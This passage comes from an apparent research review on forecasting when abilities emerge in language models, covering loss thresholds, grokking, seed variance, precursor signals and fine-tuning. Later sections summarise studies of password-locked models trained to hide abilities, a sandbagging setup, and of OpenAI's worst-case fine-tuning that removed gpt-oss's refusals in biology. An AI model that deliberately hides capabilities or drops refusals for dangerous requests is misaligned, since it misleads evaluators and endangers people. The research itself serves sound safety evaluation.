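A 2025 study of data mixtures by a different Gu and colleagues, summarised by Berti and colleagues, offers a possible example. The researchers mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large amount of web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, models memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Above that share, models began to learn them. A similar transition occurred as model size increased, and both transitions were visible in held-out loss, a continuous metric.

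Their explanation treats a model as having limited capacity, which training assigns to whatever reduces the loss most. If a model of size M has a loss on web text of A × M^(−α) + C, where A and C are constants, a little extra capacity reduces that loss by an amount proportional to 1/M^(α+1), which shrinks as the model grows. Using that capacity to store a rare fact instead reduces the loss by an amount proportional to how often the fact appears. The model therefore stores nothing about the fact until it is large enough that storing the fact would reduce the loss more than further improvement on web text. With α = 0.3, a model ten times larger would learn facts about twenty times rarer.

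If the theory is right, there is no hidden progress in some flat stretches, because the model has not yet learned anything about the material. The theory also suggests that a developer could forecast an ability by increasing the share of relevant text in small models' training data until they learn it, then calculating how large a model would need to be to learn it from the ordinary mixture. That requires knowing which text the ability depends on, which is easier for biographies than for an exam on 57 subjects. The theory describes models that have trained long enough to use their capacity well, so it doesn't directly explain why three models of very different sizes, still in the middle of training, all began to improve at the same loss.

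### Does the same loss bring the same abilities?

The value 2.2 applies only to the models that Du and colleagues trained. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. A passage with a total loss of 550 averages 2.2 if the tokenizer cuts it into 250 tokens, and 2.75 if it cuts it into 200. Loss also depends on the text itself, since a corpus with a lot of predictable material produces a lower loss without making the model more capable. Du and colleagues suggest comparing models on a shared public test set, with a correction for vocabulary size.

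The broader claim is that models trained on the same data have equal abilities when their losses are equal. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that the pre-training data determined how losses on different datasets and tasks relate to each other, while model size, training settings, tokenizer and even large differences in architecture generally had little effect. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports results that closely match the threshold account in small models that predict numerical sequences. Larger models needed fewer training examples to learn to recall earlier parts of a sequence, but one recall ability appeared at about the same loss across model sizes, and a second appeared at a different loss that was also shared across sizes.

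Models with nearly the same loss can differ in ability if they were trained on different data. Elhady and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, continued the pre-training of Llama 2, a mostly English model, on other languages. They trained one version only on Basque and another on Basque with 20% English text. The two versions' perplexity on Basque (the exponential of the loss) followed almost the same curve, but the version with English gained 8 points on Basque tests between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the Basque-only version never made a similar jump.

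To find the cause, Elhady and colleagues used a test without natural language, in which the model had to infer simple rules from examples, such as picking the largest number in a list. Berti and colleagues report that the model trained only on Basque lost nearly all of this ability within 2,000 steps, while the one trained on Basque and English kept more than 94% of it. The ability declined before the gap in Basque scores appeared, so this test could be used to anticipate the gap, while perplexity could not. Including English in only the first tenth of training was enough to restore the later gains. Because the two models trained on different text, the result doesn't contradict the account of Du and colleagues under the conditions they set. But it shows that a developer who adapts a model to new data can't rely on the earlier relationship between loss and performance.

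Mixture-of-experts models are a more serious problem, because the link between pre-training loss and ability fails even when the data is the same. Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. A developer can therefore add parameters without using more of them for each token. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained families of these models with between 8 and 256 experts per layer. Adding experts steadily lowered the pre-training loss, and results on TriviaQA and HellaSwag improved with it. On GSM8K, the loss on the correct answers fell at first and then rose, and accuracy could drop.

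At equal pre-training loss, models that used more experts per token did better at mathematics. Neither later reinforcement learning nor extra computation when answering removed the difference. This contradicts the assumption that f always rises as the loss falls, at least for mathematics. Du and colleagues had said that mixture-of-experts architectures were untested, but Nakamura and colleagues note that leading models now commonly use them.

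Smaller changes to the method can also affect test scores. *GLM-4.5* (2025), also from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua, describes a model with 2.5 times as many attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another. The extra heads did not lower the training loss, but they consistently raised scores on MMLU and on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. *Nexus* (2026) describes a change to the optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters, that improved performance on tests but left the pre-training loss nearly the same. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that the random starting values also have an effect in small Pythia models.

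Researchers still use loss as the main link between scale and ability, because the alternatives are less stable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that many studies found more regular trends with loss than with size or compute, although some abrupt improvements remained. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) adopt the working assumption that models trained on the same data to the same perplexity have the same capabilities. They add that those capabilities may be hard to predict, and cite a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

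The results for mixture-of-experts models and new optimizers suggest that even this assumption is too broad. A developer who has found a threshold in one model can reasonably use it for a larger model built in almost the same way. If the data, the number of experts or the optimizer changes, the developer has to measure the threshold again, which means training a model until its loss falls below it.

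## Sudden learning while the loss curve looks smooth or flat

A loss threshold marks where an ability appears, but it doesn't describe what happens inside the network before then. Researchers who examined the insides of some small networks found that training can build most of the mechanism for a task while the loss on that task barely changes, so an abrupt improvement in the outputs can come at the end of a long, steady change in the weights.

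### A task with no credit for being close

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman et al., 2022) studied a task called sparse parity. Each input is a random string of n bits, and the label is "even" or "odd" depending on how many of the bits at k positions are 1. The positions are the same for every input, but the network has to discover them. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions.

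A network that uses two of the three right positions and ignores the third is correct exactly half the time, because the third bit is random and can flip the answer. Every other wrong set of positions gives the same accuracy, so a learner can't use accuracy to distinguish a nearly right set from a completely wrong one.

Many kinds of network learned the task anyway, on inputs of up to 30 bits, of which up to 4 affected the answer. In almost all of them, loss and accuracy showed no visible progress for most of training and then improved rapidly. Each example was new, so the networks could not have been memorising.

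Barak and colleagues found evidence against the idea that training tries out solutions at random until it hits the right one. Random search would make some runs succeed almost immediately, but none of their million runs did. The time to success also depended mostly on the network's random starting weights and much less on which examples it was then trained on.

Training adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. Barak and colleagues calculated the average adjustment for a single artificial neuron whose weights all start equal, and found that weights on relevant bits get larger adjustments than the others. With k relevant bits out of n, the difference is on the order of n^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. For 3 relevant bits out of 50, the difference is about 1/50 and detecting it takes roughly 2,500 examples, ignoring constant factors. The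 adjustments therefore contain information about which bits are relevant from the start, while the outputs are still no better than guesses.

The whole course of training can be calculated for a simplified network that divides the bits into k groups with one relevant bit in each, takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the sums together. If every weight starts at 1, training leaves the irrelevant weights unchanged on average and increases each relevant weight at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. With three groups, a relevant weight w grows at the rate w², so at time t it equals 1/(1 − t). If each group has 101 bits, the relevant bit has to outweigh the sum of 100 random ones, which is typically about 10 in size.

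| Time | Each relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.03% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 51.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 93% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100% |

About halfway through, the relevant weights have doubled, but accuracy is only 50.2%, and an evaluator would need about 250,000 test questions to distinguish that from guessing. With ten groups instead of three, the same doubling would leave accuracy less than a millionth of a percentage point above chance, which no practical test could detect. Barak and colleagues prove that when there are three or more groups and the groups are large, the network spends nearly all its training time at an error rate of 49% or more.

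In ordinary networks, the largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value grew gradually during the plateau, in a way that distinguished real learning from training on random labels. Someone watching the weights could therefore have seen progress that was not visible in the loss. The plateau depends on the network design as well as the task, since the error fell steadily from the beginning in two of the designs.

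### Grokking

A similar delay, called grokking, occurs in networks that see the same examples many times. The network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Barak and colleagues produced grokking in the parity task by limiting the number of training examples.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed account in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on the test sums stayed low for around 10,000 passes through the training data before rising to nearly 100%.

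Nanda and colleagues analyzed the finished network and worked out how it adds two numbers, a and b. It turns each number into an angle on a circle, adds the two angles, and scores each possible answer c by how closely its angle matches the sum. The score is cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer. At any one value of w, some wrong answers score almost as high, so the network adds up the scores for five values of w, which the researchers call key frequencies.

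Once they knew the key frequencies, they could test earlier versions of the network for the same method. To compute the restricted loss, they removed nearly everything from the outputs except the components at the key frequencies. To compute the excluded loss, they removed only those components and tested the network on its training sums. This removal makes a network that adds by rotation perform much worse but hardly affects one that relies on memory.

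During the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the training and test losses stayed flat, but the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose as the network gradually switched from memory to rotation. The test loss dropped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, while weight decay, a common training technique that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorised answers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes three stages, with weight decay pruning the frequencies that the network doesn't use.

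The test loss is a continuous metric, and for 8,000 passes it did not reflect the change under way. Parity and modular addition therefore prove that a flat output metric can coexist with steady internal progress. They are weaker evidence about language models. The networks of Nanda and colleagues didn't grok without weight decay or something similar, and with enough training examples the delay disappeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey, says that grokking occurs almost exclusively in closed problems like these, and that nobody has shown that the numerical results carry over to large-scale pre-training. Reinforcement learning can produce similar delayed jumps, but the model must also find a first success to learn from.

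### Abrupt changes inside a smooth average

In a language model, an abrupt change can be too small to show in the overall loss. If one token in 100,000 depends on a certain skill, and learning the skill cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0, the overall loss falls by only 0.00005.

Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Barez and colleagues, looked for sudden learning by tracking the loss on individual examples and grouping examples whose losses changed in similar ways. The groups corresponded to concepts that the model learned abruptly, without any unusual change in the average loss.

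The survey also covers language models in which an internal structure formed before the related ability. In one study, attention patterns that follow the syntax of a sentence appeared during a sharp drop in the loss, before the model improved on a grammar test. Suppressing the patterns delayed the improvement, which is evidence that they helped cause it. In another study, the parts of the model that retrieve facts formed while its factual knowledge was on a plateau, before that knowledge improved rapidly.

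### The same training with different random seeds

Plots of ability against model size usually show one model at each size. Every training run depends on a random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated the same training with many seeds to see how much the outcome varied.

In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the models split into a cluster that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. No model succeeded below a certain size, and the successful cluster appeared abruptly when the models reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer. The share of successful runs then grew gradually with size, while the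 most common score jumped at a larger size, when success became the usual outcome.

Since exact-match scoring can create artificial jumps, Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the largest loss on any one of its tokens. Like exact match, this continuous metric gives an answer a good score only if the model assigns a high probability to every token. The two clusters remained. The metric ignores all but the worst token, so it could still miss progress on the other digits. However, Zhao and colleagues also found clusters under an ordinary likelihood score in two further experiments.

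One of these used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models. Training them from scratch many times would have taken too much compute, so the researchers randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer, then continued training on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, on which Du and colleagues had found a loss threshold. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, most copies of the model with half a billion parameters scored close to zero. At 10%, some copies still scored near zero, while the others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all the copies scored about 25% or higher. A model three times larger reached that level consistently with the 10% mixture.

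The copies that scored near zero had failed to learn the answer format, so the experiment is mainly about randomness in learning the format, not the exam's subjects. The training losses of all the copies formed a single cluster, so they gave no sign that the copies differed so much.

In the other experiment, small models learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fitted two different rules. Most of the six-layer models applied the correct rule to every new sentence, but some consistently applied the wrong one.

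A made-up example shows how such variation affects a curve with one model per size. Suppose a successful run scores 80 points and a failed run scores 0, and that runs at five increasing sizes succeed with probabilities of 5%, 20%, 40%, 65% and 90%. The average score rises gradually from 4 to 72. But a developer who trains one model of each size has a 63% chance of seeing a single jump from 0 to 80 with no later drop, which could come at any of the last four sizes. Another developer using the same method could easily see the jump at a different size.

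A score of zero from one model therefore doesn't show that models of its size can't learn the task. A finer metric on the failed model may not help either, because larger models have a higher chance of success, and one run isn't enough to estimate that chance. Developers can estimate it by training more models of the same size. If 5% of runs succeed, 20 runs have a 64% chance of including at least one success. Developers can afford that many runs for small models but not for their largest.

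It isn't clear how often this kind of variation affects ordinary pre-training. Barez and colleagues cite van der Wal and colleagues (2025), who compared training runs with different seeds and found that abilities generally appeared at similar stages, although some runs differed substantially. Zhao and colleagues focused their experiments on model sizes and data mixtures where success is uncertain, so their results probably show more variation than a developer would usually see.

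### Abilities that need several parts at once

An ability may appear suddenly because it depends on several simpler ones. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, using image generators trained on pictures of simple shapes. Each shape was a circle or triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The researchers left some combinations out of the training data, including small blue triangles, and then asked the models to draw the missing combinations.

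The models were bad at drawing small blue triangles until about the 40th pass through the data, when they suddenly improved. Separate tests for shape, size and colour showed that the models could produce the right shape and size long before they could reliably change the colour. The combined score multiplies the three results, so it stayed low until the models could change the colour too.

Okawa and colleagues describe the general effect with a simple formula. Suppose an ability needs n parts, and at each training step the model has a probability p of learning any part that it still lacks. If the parts are independent and the model never forgets one, the probability that it has them all after t steps is

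P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With p = 1% and ten parts, the model has a 63% chance of knowing any given part after 100 steps, but only a 1% chance of knowing all ten. After 200 steps the chances are 87% and 24%, and after 300 steps they are 95% and 60%.

When Okawa and colleagues averaged the results for the three features instead of multiplying them, the score rose smoothly. They call this deceptive, and it is deceptive as a measure of whether the model can draw a small blue triangle. But for early warning, an evaluator needs separate scores for the parts of an ability, which requires knowing what the parts are. The score for the slowest part is a better guide than the average because that part determines when the model gains the whole ability.

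Percolation theory offers a different explanation, in which a model connects many small facts until they form a whole. Suppose a language has 1,000 nouns and 1,000 adjectives, and any adjective can go with any noun, but the model sees only some of the pairs. It may infer that a new pair is valid if a chain of known pairs links the two words. For example, it can infer "stoic lawyer" from "tall man", "tall lawyer" and "stoic man".

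If the model learns pairs at random, the links spread abruptly. After 500 pairs, the words form many small groups, and chains link less than 0.1% of all possible noun–adjective pairs. At about 1,000 pairs, a large group starts to form. By 1,500 pairs, chains link about 34% of the possible pairs, and by 2,000 they link about 63%, though the model has seen only 0.2% of the million pairs. In general, the large group starts to form when the number of pairs learned is near the square root of the number of possible pairs.

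Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, tested the theory on small transformers trained on an artificial language with 900 entities and, in some runs, 18,000 or more properties. The models learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At about 1,000 steps, they suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and the loss dropped at the same time. Later, they began to combine entities and descriptions they had never seen together.

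The theory predicts that the delay before this last change should grow in proportion to the square root of the number of properties. That matched the results for two measures, including a continuous one, the probability that the model gave to valid descriptions. But for putting scrambled sentences in order, the delay grew as the number of properties to the power of 1.5, or nearly 2 when the language had twice as many entities. Lubana and colleagues couldn't explain why.

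An evaluator who knew the structure of the language could count the pairs a model had learned and estimate how close it was to the threshold. For natural language, nobody has a comparable list of what a model must connect. Lubana and colleagues suggest looking for tasks that improve at the same moment, working out what they have in common, and building a test for that. Such a test could give warning in later training runs, but it can only be built after the jump has happened once.

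### Forecasts for individual training runs

According to Barez and colleagues, researchers looking for early warning signs nearly always study the finished mechanism first and then look for traces of it in earlier versions of the same model. A real warning sign has to appear before the outcome is known, and it shouldn't appear in models that never develop the ability.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to meet both requirements for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" has appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, a model with this ability predicts "B". The usual mechanism involves two attention heads in successive layers. The first, called a previous-token head, records which token came before each token. The second uses these records to find what followed "A" last time. The first head cannot perform induction without the second,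 but it can form earlier, so Howe used it as the warning sign.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different seeds. A warning that induction was about to appear was triggered when a score for the previous-token head passed a fixed level. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the warning came a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15% of the training time before induction appeared. The models triggered the warning in almost exactly the same order as they acquired induction. A rule based on the training loss predicted this order equally well, but its warning came a median of only 50 steps before induction.

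The forecasts were also more accurate than a simple guess. Predicting the middle of the observed range for every model would give errors of up to 875 steps. Howe used half the models to calculate a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and it contained the correct time for all 15 of the others. The internal signal therefore provided information about each run beyond the typical time.

To measure false alarms, Howe trained models that could not develop induction. Ten were trained on text without repeated sequences, and five had only one layer, too few for the mechanism. The alarm went off in none of them. Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous token also helps with ordinary predictions. There, the previous-token head formed whether or not the model could learn induction, and the alarm went off in all ten models that could not.

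The remedy was to require a second signal, a small improvement in the model's predictions on repeated text. The combined alarm never went off in these ten models, and it went off a median of 1,900 steps early in ten models that did learn induction. Across all the experiments, it raised no false alarms in 33 models that could not develop the ability, though this result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. But the combined alarm can't anticipate a jump if the outputs don't change at all beforehand, because it requires some improvement in them.

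Howe also fixed the rules in advance and tested them on new models. The forecast interval was right for all 10 models with a different width and less repetition, and for 9 of 10 trained on a different language. But changing the learning rate or batch size more than doubled the delay between the alarm and the ability. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came after 84% of the time induction took to appear. An interval based on this proportion worked better, and was right in all five runs at a new learning rate.

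In public language models, Howe could check only the order of events. The previous-token head appeared before induction in three model families, Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2. An early OLMo-2 checkpoint, saved after 1 billion tokens, had the head but showed no induction. Because developers usually release one run for each configuration, Howe couldn't use these models to test whether the method predicts differences between runs.

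Other researchers have looked for signals that don't require knowledge of a particular mechanism. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) describes a detector that detected 80% of grokking transitions, with a median warning of 1,068 steps, but also went off in half of the runs that never grokked. That false alarm rate makes it of little use by itself, especially if most runs don't grok. In *Feature Lottery?* (2026), an internal signal in an image network distinguished altered training from normal training about eight epochs before a measure of performance did. However, the change was gradual, there was only one run per condition, the alarm levels were chosen afterwards, and the signal could precede either an improvement or a decline.

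Howe's attempt at a general detector seemed to warn of grokking 34,200 steps in advance. When Howe tested it on new runs, it raised false alarms, and it turned out to be reacting largely to the researcher's changes to the training rather than to the approaching ability.

### Finding a precursor of an ability nobody has seen

The best internal measures so far come from mechanisms that researchers already understood. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to identify the five frequencies. Howe could choose the previous-token head because earlier researchers had studied induction in trained models. Nanda and colleagues say that their measures can't be used to predict when a network will grok, since nobody knows what level they must reach first.

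Even closely related tasks can need different measures of progress. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) compared arithmetic operations and found that the number of important frequencies tracked progress well in modular addition, while a different property of the frequencies worked for multiplication. Someone who had studied only addition would probably have tracked the wrong quantity on multiplication.

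Parity is the closest to an exception, because Barak and colleagues based their measure on the mathematics of the task, not on a finished network. But they had a complete description of the task, which nobody has for an ability such as writing a working exploit for a software flaw. The measure also tracks only how far the weights have moved, which isn't enough to determine what a network is learning.

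Internal progress doesn't guarantee that the ability will follow, either. In some of Howe's modular arithmetic experiments, networks that had built the right structure but were prevented from using it showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks did before improving. No detector Howe tried could separate the two groups while keeping false alarms to 5% or less.

A developer has a better chance of anticipating a jump when the ability has already appeared elsewhere, such as in a smaller model trained on more relevant data. Researchers can then study the mechanism there and look for its parts in the larger model. To measure false alarms, they can also train versions that can't acquire the ability. Howe recommends that laboratories build a collection of these blocked models. So far, Howe has demonstrated the full procedure for one ability, in models small enough to train on a single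 consumer graphics card.

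## Fine-tuning that brings out or adds an ability

Supervised fine-tuning, the most common form, trains a model on prompts paired with good answers, making the tokens of those answers more likely. A run may use only a few hundred examples, so a model that scores zero on a task can start to succeed within hours. If the developer has released the weights, anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune the model.

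### Why a few examples can be enough

A model may fail a test because it answers in the wrong format, doesn't recognise the task, or lacks the necessary knowledge. Fine-tuning can correct all three problems, but the amount of data it needs varies widely.

Learning a format takes few examples because the format is the same for every question. Learning to recognise a task can take just one, as with the cipher. Learning missing knowledge takes many more if the model has to learn each fact separately, as with the codebook.

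In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that models learn almost all their knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that later training mostly teaches them which format to use with users. Supporters point out that a model can adapt to a new task with few examples or few changed parameters. Critics have found many tasks on which performance levels off only after a lot of fine-tuning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributes part of the dispute to vague definitions of "knowledge" and "capabilities". Both findings can be correct, since they concern different tasks.

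Even within one fine-tuning run, a model learns some facts much more easily than others. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes models learning the identifiers that a medical catalogue assigns to symptoms and other abnormal traits. The models eventually learned all the identifiers they had partly known beforehand, but only 60% of the unknown ones. Early in training, they learned 21.1% of the partly known identifiers per pass through the data, compared with 9.7% of the unknown ones. They had stopped learning partly known identifiers by the tenth pass, but were still learning unknown ones at the twentieth.

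### Telling the causes apart

Varying the number of training examples can show what a model was missing. If it lacked only the format or didn't recognise the task, its score should rise steeply and then level off. If it lacked knowledge, its score should keep rising as the examples cover more of the subject.

Excess description length per example offers a similar test. Donoway and colleagues expect it to fall steadily as the training set grows when fine-tuning only brings out an existing ability. It can rise when fine-tuning teaches a new ability, but it can fall at first while the model learns the format, so results from a few small training sets may be misleading.

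Changing the content of the examples provides a further check. The table shows what to expect in idealised cases.

| Training examples | Format missing | Task not recognised | Knowledge missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few, with answers shuffled between questions | Improves | Little change | Little change |
| A few, with correct answers | Improves | Improves | Improves on those facts |
| Many, with correct answers, all on one topic | Improves on all topics | Improves on all topics | Improves on that topic |

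The test with shuffled answers has to be short, because a long run would teach the model to guess. The three causes also occur together in real tasks.

The best causal evidence comes from experiments that control what the model knows beforehand. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching models a relevant skill, such as multiplication, cut the information they later needed for the target task by a factor of about 10 to 100. After that initial training, the target task required only elicitation rather than teaching.

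### A forecast from fine-tuned small models

Fine-tuning can also help predict when an ability will appear in models that haven't been fine-tuned. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked whether a developer whose models all perform at chance can predict the pre-training loss at which later models will start to improve. They focused on few-shot performance, where the model sees a few worked examples in the prompt but gets no extra training.

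They used saved versions of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and four tasks. Two were MMLU and GSM8K, on which Du and colleagues had found loss thresholds. The others were CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and CoLA, in which the model judges whether sentences are grammatical. The 3-billion-parameter models performed at or very close to chance on all four, while the larger ones had begun to improve by the end of their training.

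When Snell and colleagues plotted scores against loss, they got a flat line that bends upwards at an "elbow". They described it with the formula

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's pre-training loss, E is the loss at the elbow, B is the score before the elbow and A is the slope after it. Fine-tuning on the task moved the elbow to a higher loss, so weaker models began to succeed. Models of different sizes with the same loss behaved alike, and more fine-tuning data moved the elbow further. With D fine-tuning examples, its position followed

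E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are constants fitted to the data.

To make a forecast, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter versions on training sets of many sizes and fitted both formulas together. They gave the most weight to the smallest sets, which often had a few hundred examples. Then they set D to the number of worked examples in the few-shot prompt and calculated where the elbow would be.

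With invented values of k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.75, using natural logarithms, the elbow is at a loss of 2.15 after fine-tuning on 3,000 examples and at 2.04 after 300. A model with a loss of 2.1 would therefore beat chance only with the larger training set. With five examples in a prompt, the elbow is at 1.83, a loss that perhaps no available model has reached. Treating prompt examples as fine-tuning examples has no theoretical basis, but the forecasts changed little when Snell and colleagues used somewhat different values of D.

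They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true elbow, which they found from the larger models. To test how far ahead the method could forecast, they removed the most advanced of the small models from the data and repeated the forecast. The table shows the error with all the data. It also shows how much more computing power it took to train the first model past the elbow than to train the most advanced model used in the earliest successful forecast.

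| Task | Error in predicted loss | Compute lead |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 0.064 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 1.9 times |

The limit of 0.1 is generous. In Meta's Llama 2 family, the 34- and 70-billion-parameter models differ in loss by only 0.075, so a forecast within the limit could be wrong about the required model size by more than a factor of two.

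The forecasts could also fail badly when the data changed slightly. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out the most advanced model raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985. On MMLU, the forecast stayed accurate when two models were removed, but removing a third raised the error to 0.66. Snell and colleagues had drawn two random samples of training examples at each training-set size, and on CommonsenseQA the error was 0.035 with one set of samples and 1.56 with the other.

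The uncertainty estimates did not reliably indicate errors. Even with all the data, the true elbow fell outside the 90% interval on MMLU and CoLA. On CoLA, the models began to improve at a higher loss than any in the interval, so earlier than expected. A developer making a real forecast has no larger model to check it against, but can at least repeat the calculation without the newest model to see whether the forecast changes.

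Snell and colleagues also tried a harder task, the APPS programming test, on which the largest Llama 2 model solved only 0.16% of problems at the first attempt. Fine-tuning three Llama 2 models again moved the elbow. The researchers predicted that a model trained on the same data would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. No larger Llama 2 model existed to test the prediction.

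The warning in these experiments came from fine-tuning the models. Scoring them without fine-tuning was not enough, because on MMLU and CommonsenseQA even a continuous score based on the log-probabilities of the answers improved suddenly. The method requires suitable training examples and many fine-tuning runs, and before starting, a developer has to suspect that the ability might appear.

It isn't clear why fine-tuning moves the elbow. It may bring out abilities the model already has, or speed up a change that further pre-training would have caused. Snell and colleagues found that the elbow for MMLU moved little when they added worked examples to the prompt or used prefix tuning, which trains a set of artificial inputs but leaves the model's weights alone. Changing the weights did move it. Even the most restricted form of LoRA, a method that limits how the weights can change, moved the elbow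 about as far as full fine-tuning, although for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights it trains 8,192 numbers instead of about 17 million.

The prefix-tuning results suggest that the answer format is not the whole explanation, since a trained prefix should be able to convey a format. But larger prefixes were hard to train, so the comparison is inconclusive. Snell and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may work less well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills.

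### Abilities hidden on purpose

Researchers can't be sure whether an ordinary model already had an ability before fine-tuning. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding known abilities. They trained strong models to imitate the answers of a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, aiming to match the score the models got with it.

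On programming and mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU required a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a long answer contains more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

Suppose a locked model starts with odds of a million to one that bad answers are wanted rather than good ones. If good behaviour gets 90% of multiple-choice questions right and bad behaviour gets 25%, each correct letter multiplies the odds in favour of good behaviour by 3.6, so an ideal learner needs 11 correct letters to reach even odds. A single 200-token program is enough if each token is 10% more likely under good behaviour, because the whole program multiplies the odds by about 190 million.

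Fine-tuning on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and training on one subject could restore performance in subjects locked with different passwords. If fine-tuning had been teaching the models separate pieces of knowledge, it should have improved mostly the training topic. Training on a subject that had never been locked was much less effective at restoring performance.

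Poor examples gave worse results. When the solutions came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but did not recover their full ability, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude model. The same problem would arise if a model's hidden ability exceeded that of the people writing the examples.

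They also tried reinforcement learning. It recovered most of the hidden ability on programming, but did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one and rarely found a correct solution. Prompting can do even worse, as it did on the hidden coding ability in *The Elicitation Game*.

These experiments show that a simple prompt can miss an ability that one example brings out, but not how often this happens in ordinary models or how many examples they would need. The locks were recent, shallow changes to models that already performed the task well. In a test with tiny models, those trained with the locked behaviour from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards. A natural ability may also be less developed than one that researchers strengthened before hiding it. Failure on a password-locked model is good evidence against an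 elicitation method, but success doesn't guarantee that the method will work elsewhere.

### Worst-case fine-tuning before release

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have begun to test what others could achieve by fine-tuning them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who couldn't train such a model from scratch. It then used its own reinforcement learning methods to make the larger gpt-oss model, with about 120 billion parameters, as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

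The biology fine-tuning trained the model to stop refusing requests, answer specialist questions and use a web browser. The original model scored zero on one test of long written answers because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of 20%. Much of such a jump can come from removing refusals, so it is poor evidence that the model learned new biology. Even after targeted training, the model remained worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

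The gains in cybersecurity were much smaller. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, but its improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the browser rarely helped. Many failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, which OpenAI had tried to correct in earlier training.

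The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, its average was similar to o3's and about 3 to 5 points above that of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that fine-tuning had not brought gpt-oss to the "High" level of risk in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help novices to create known threats.

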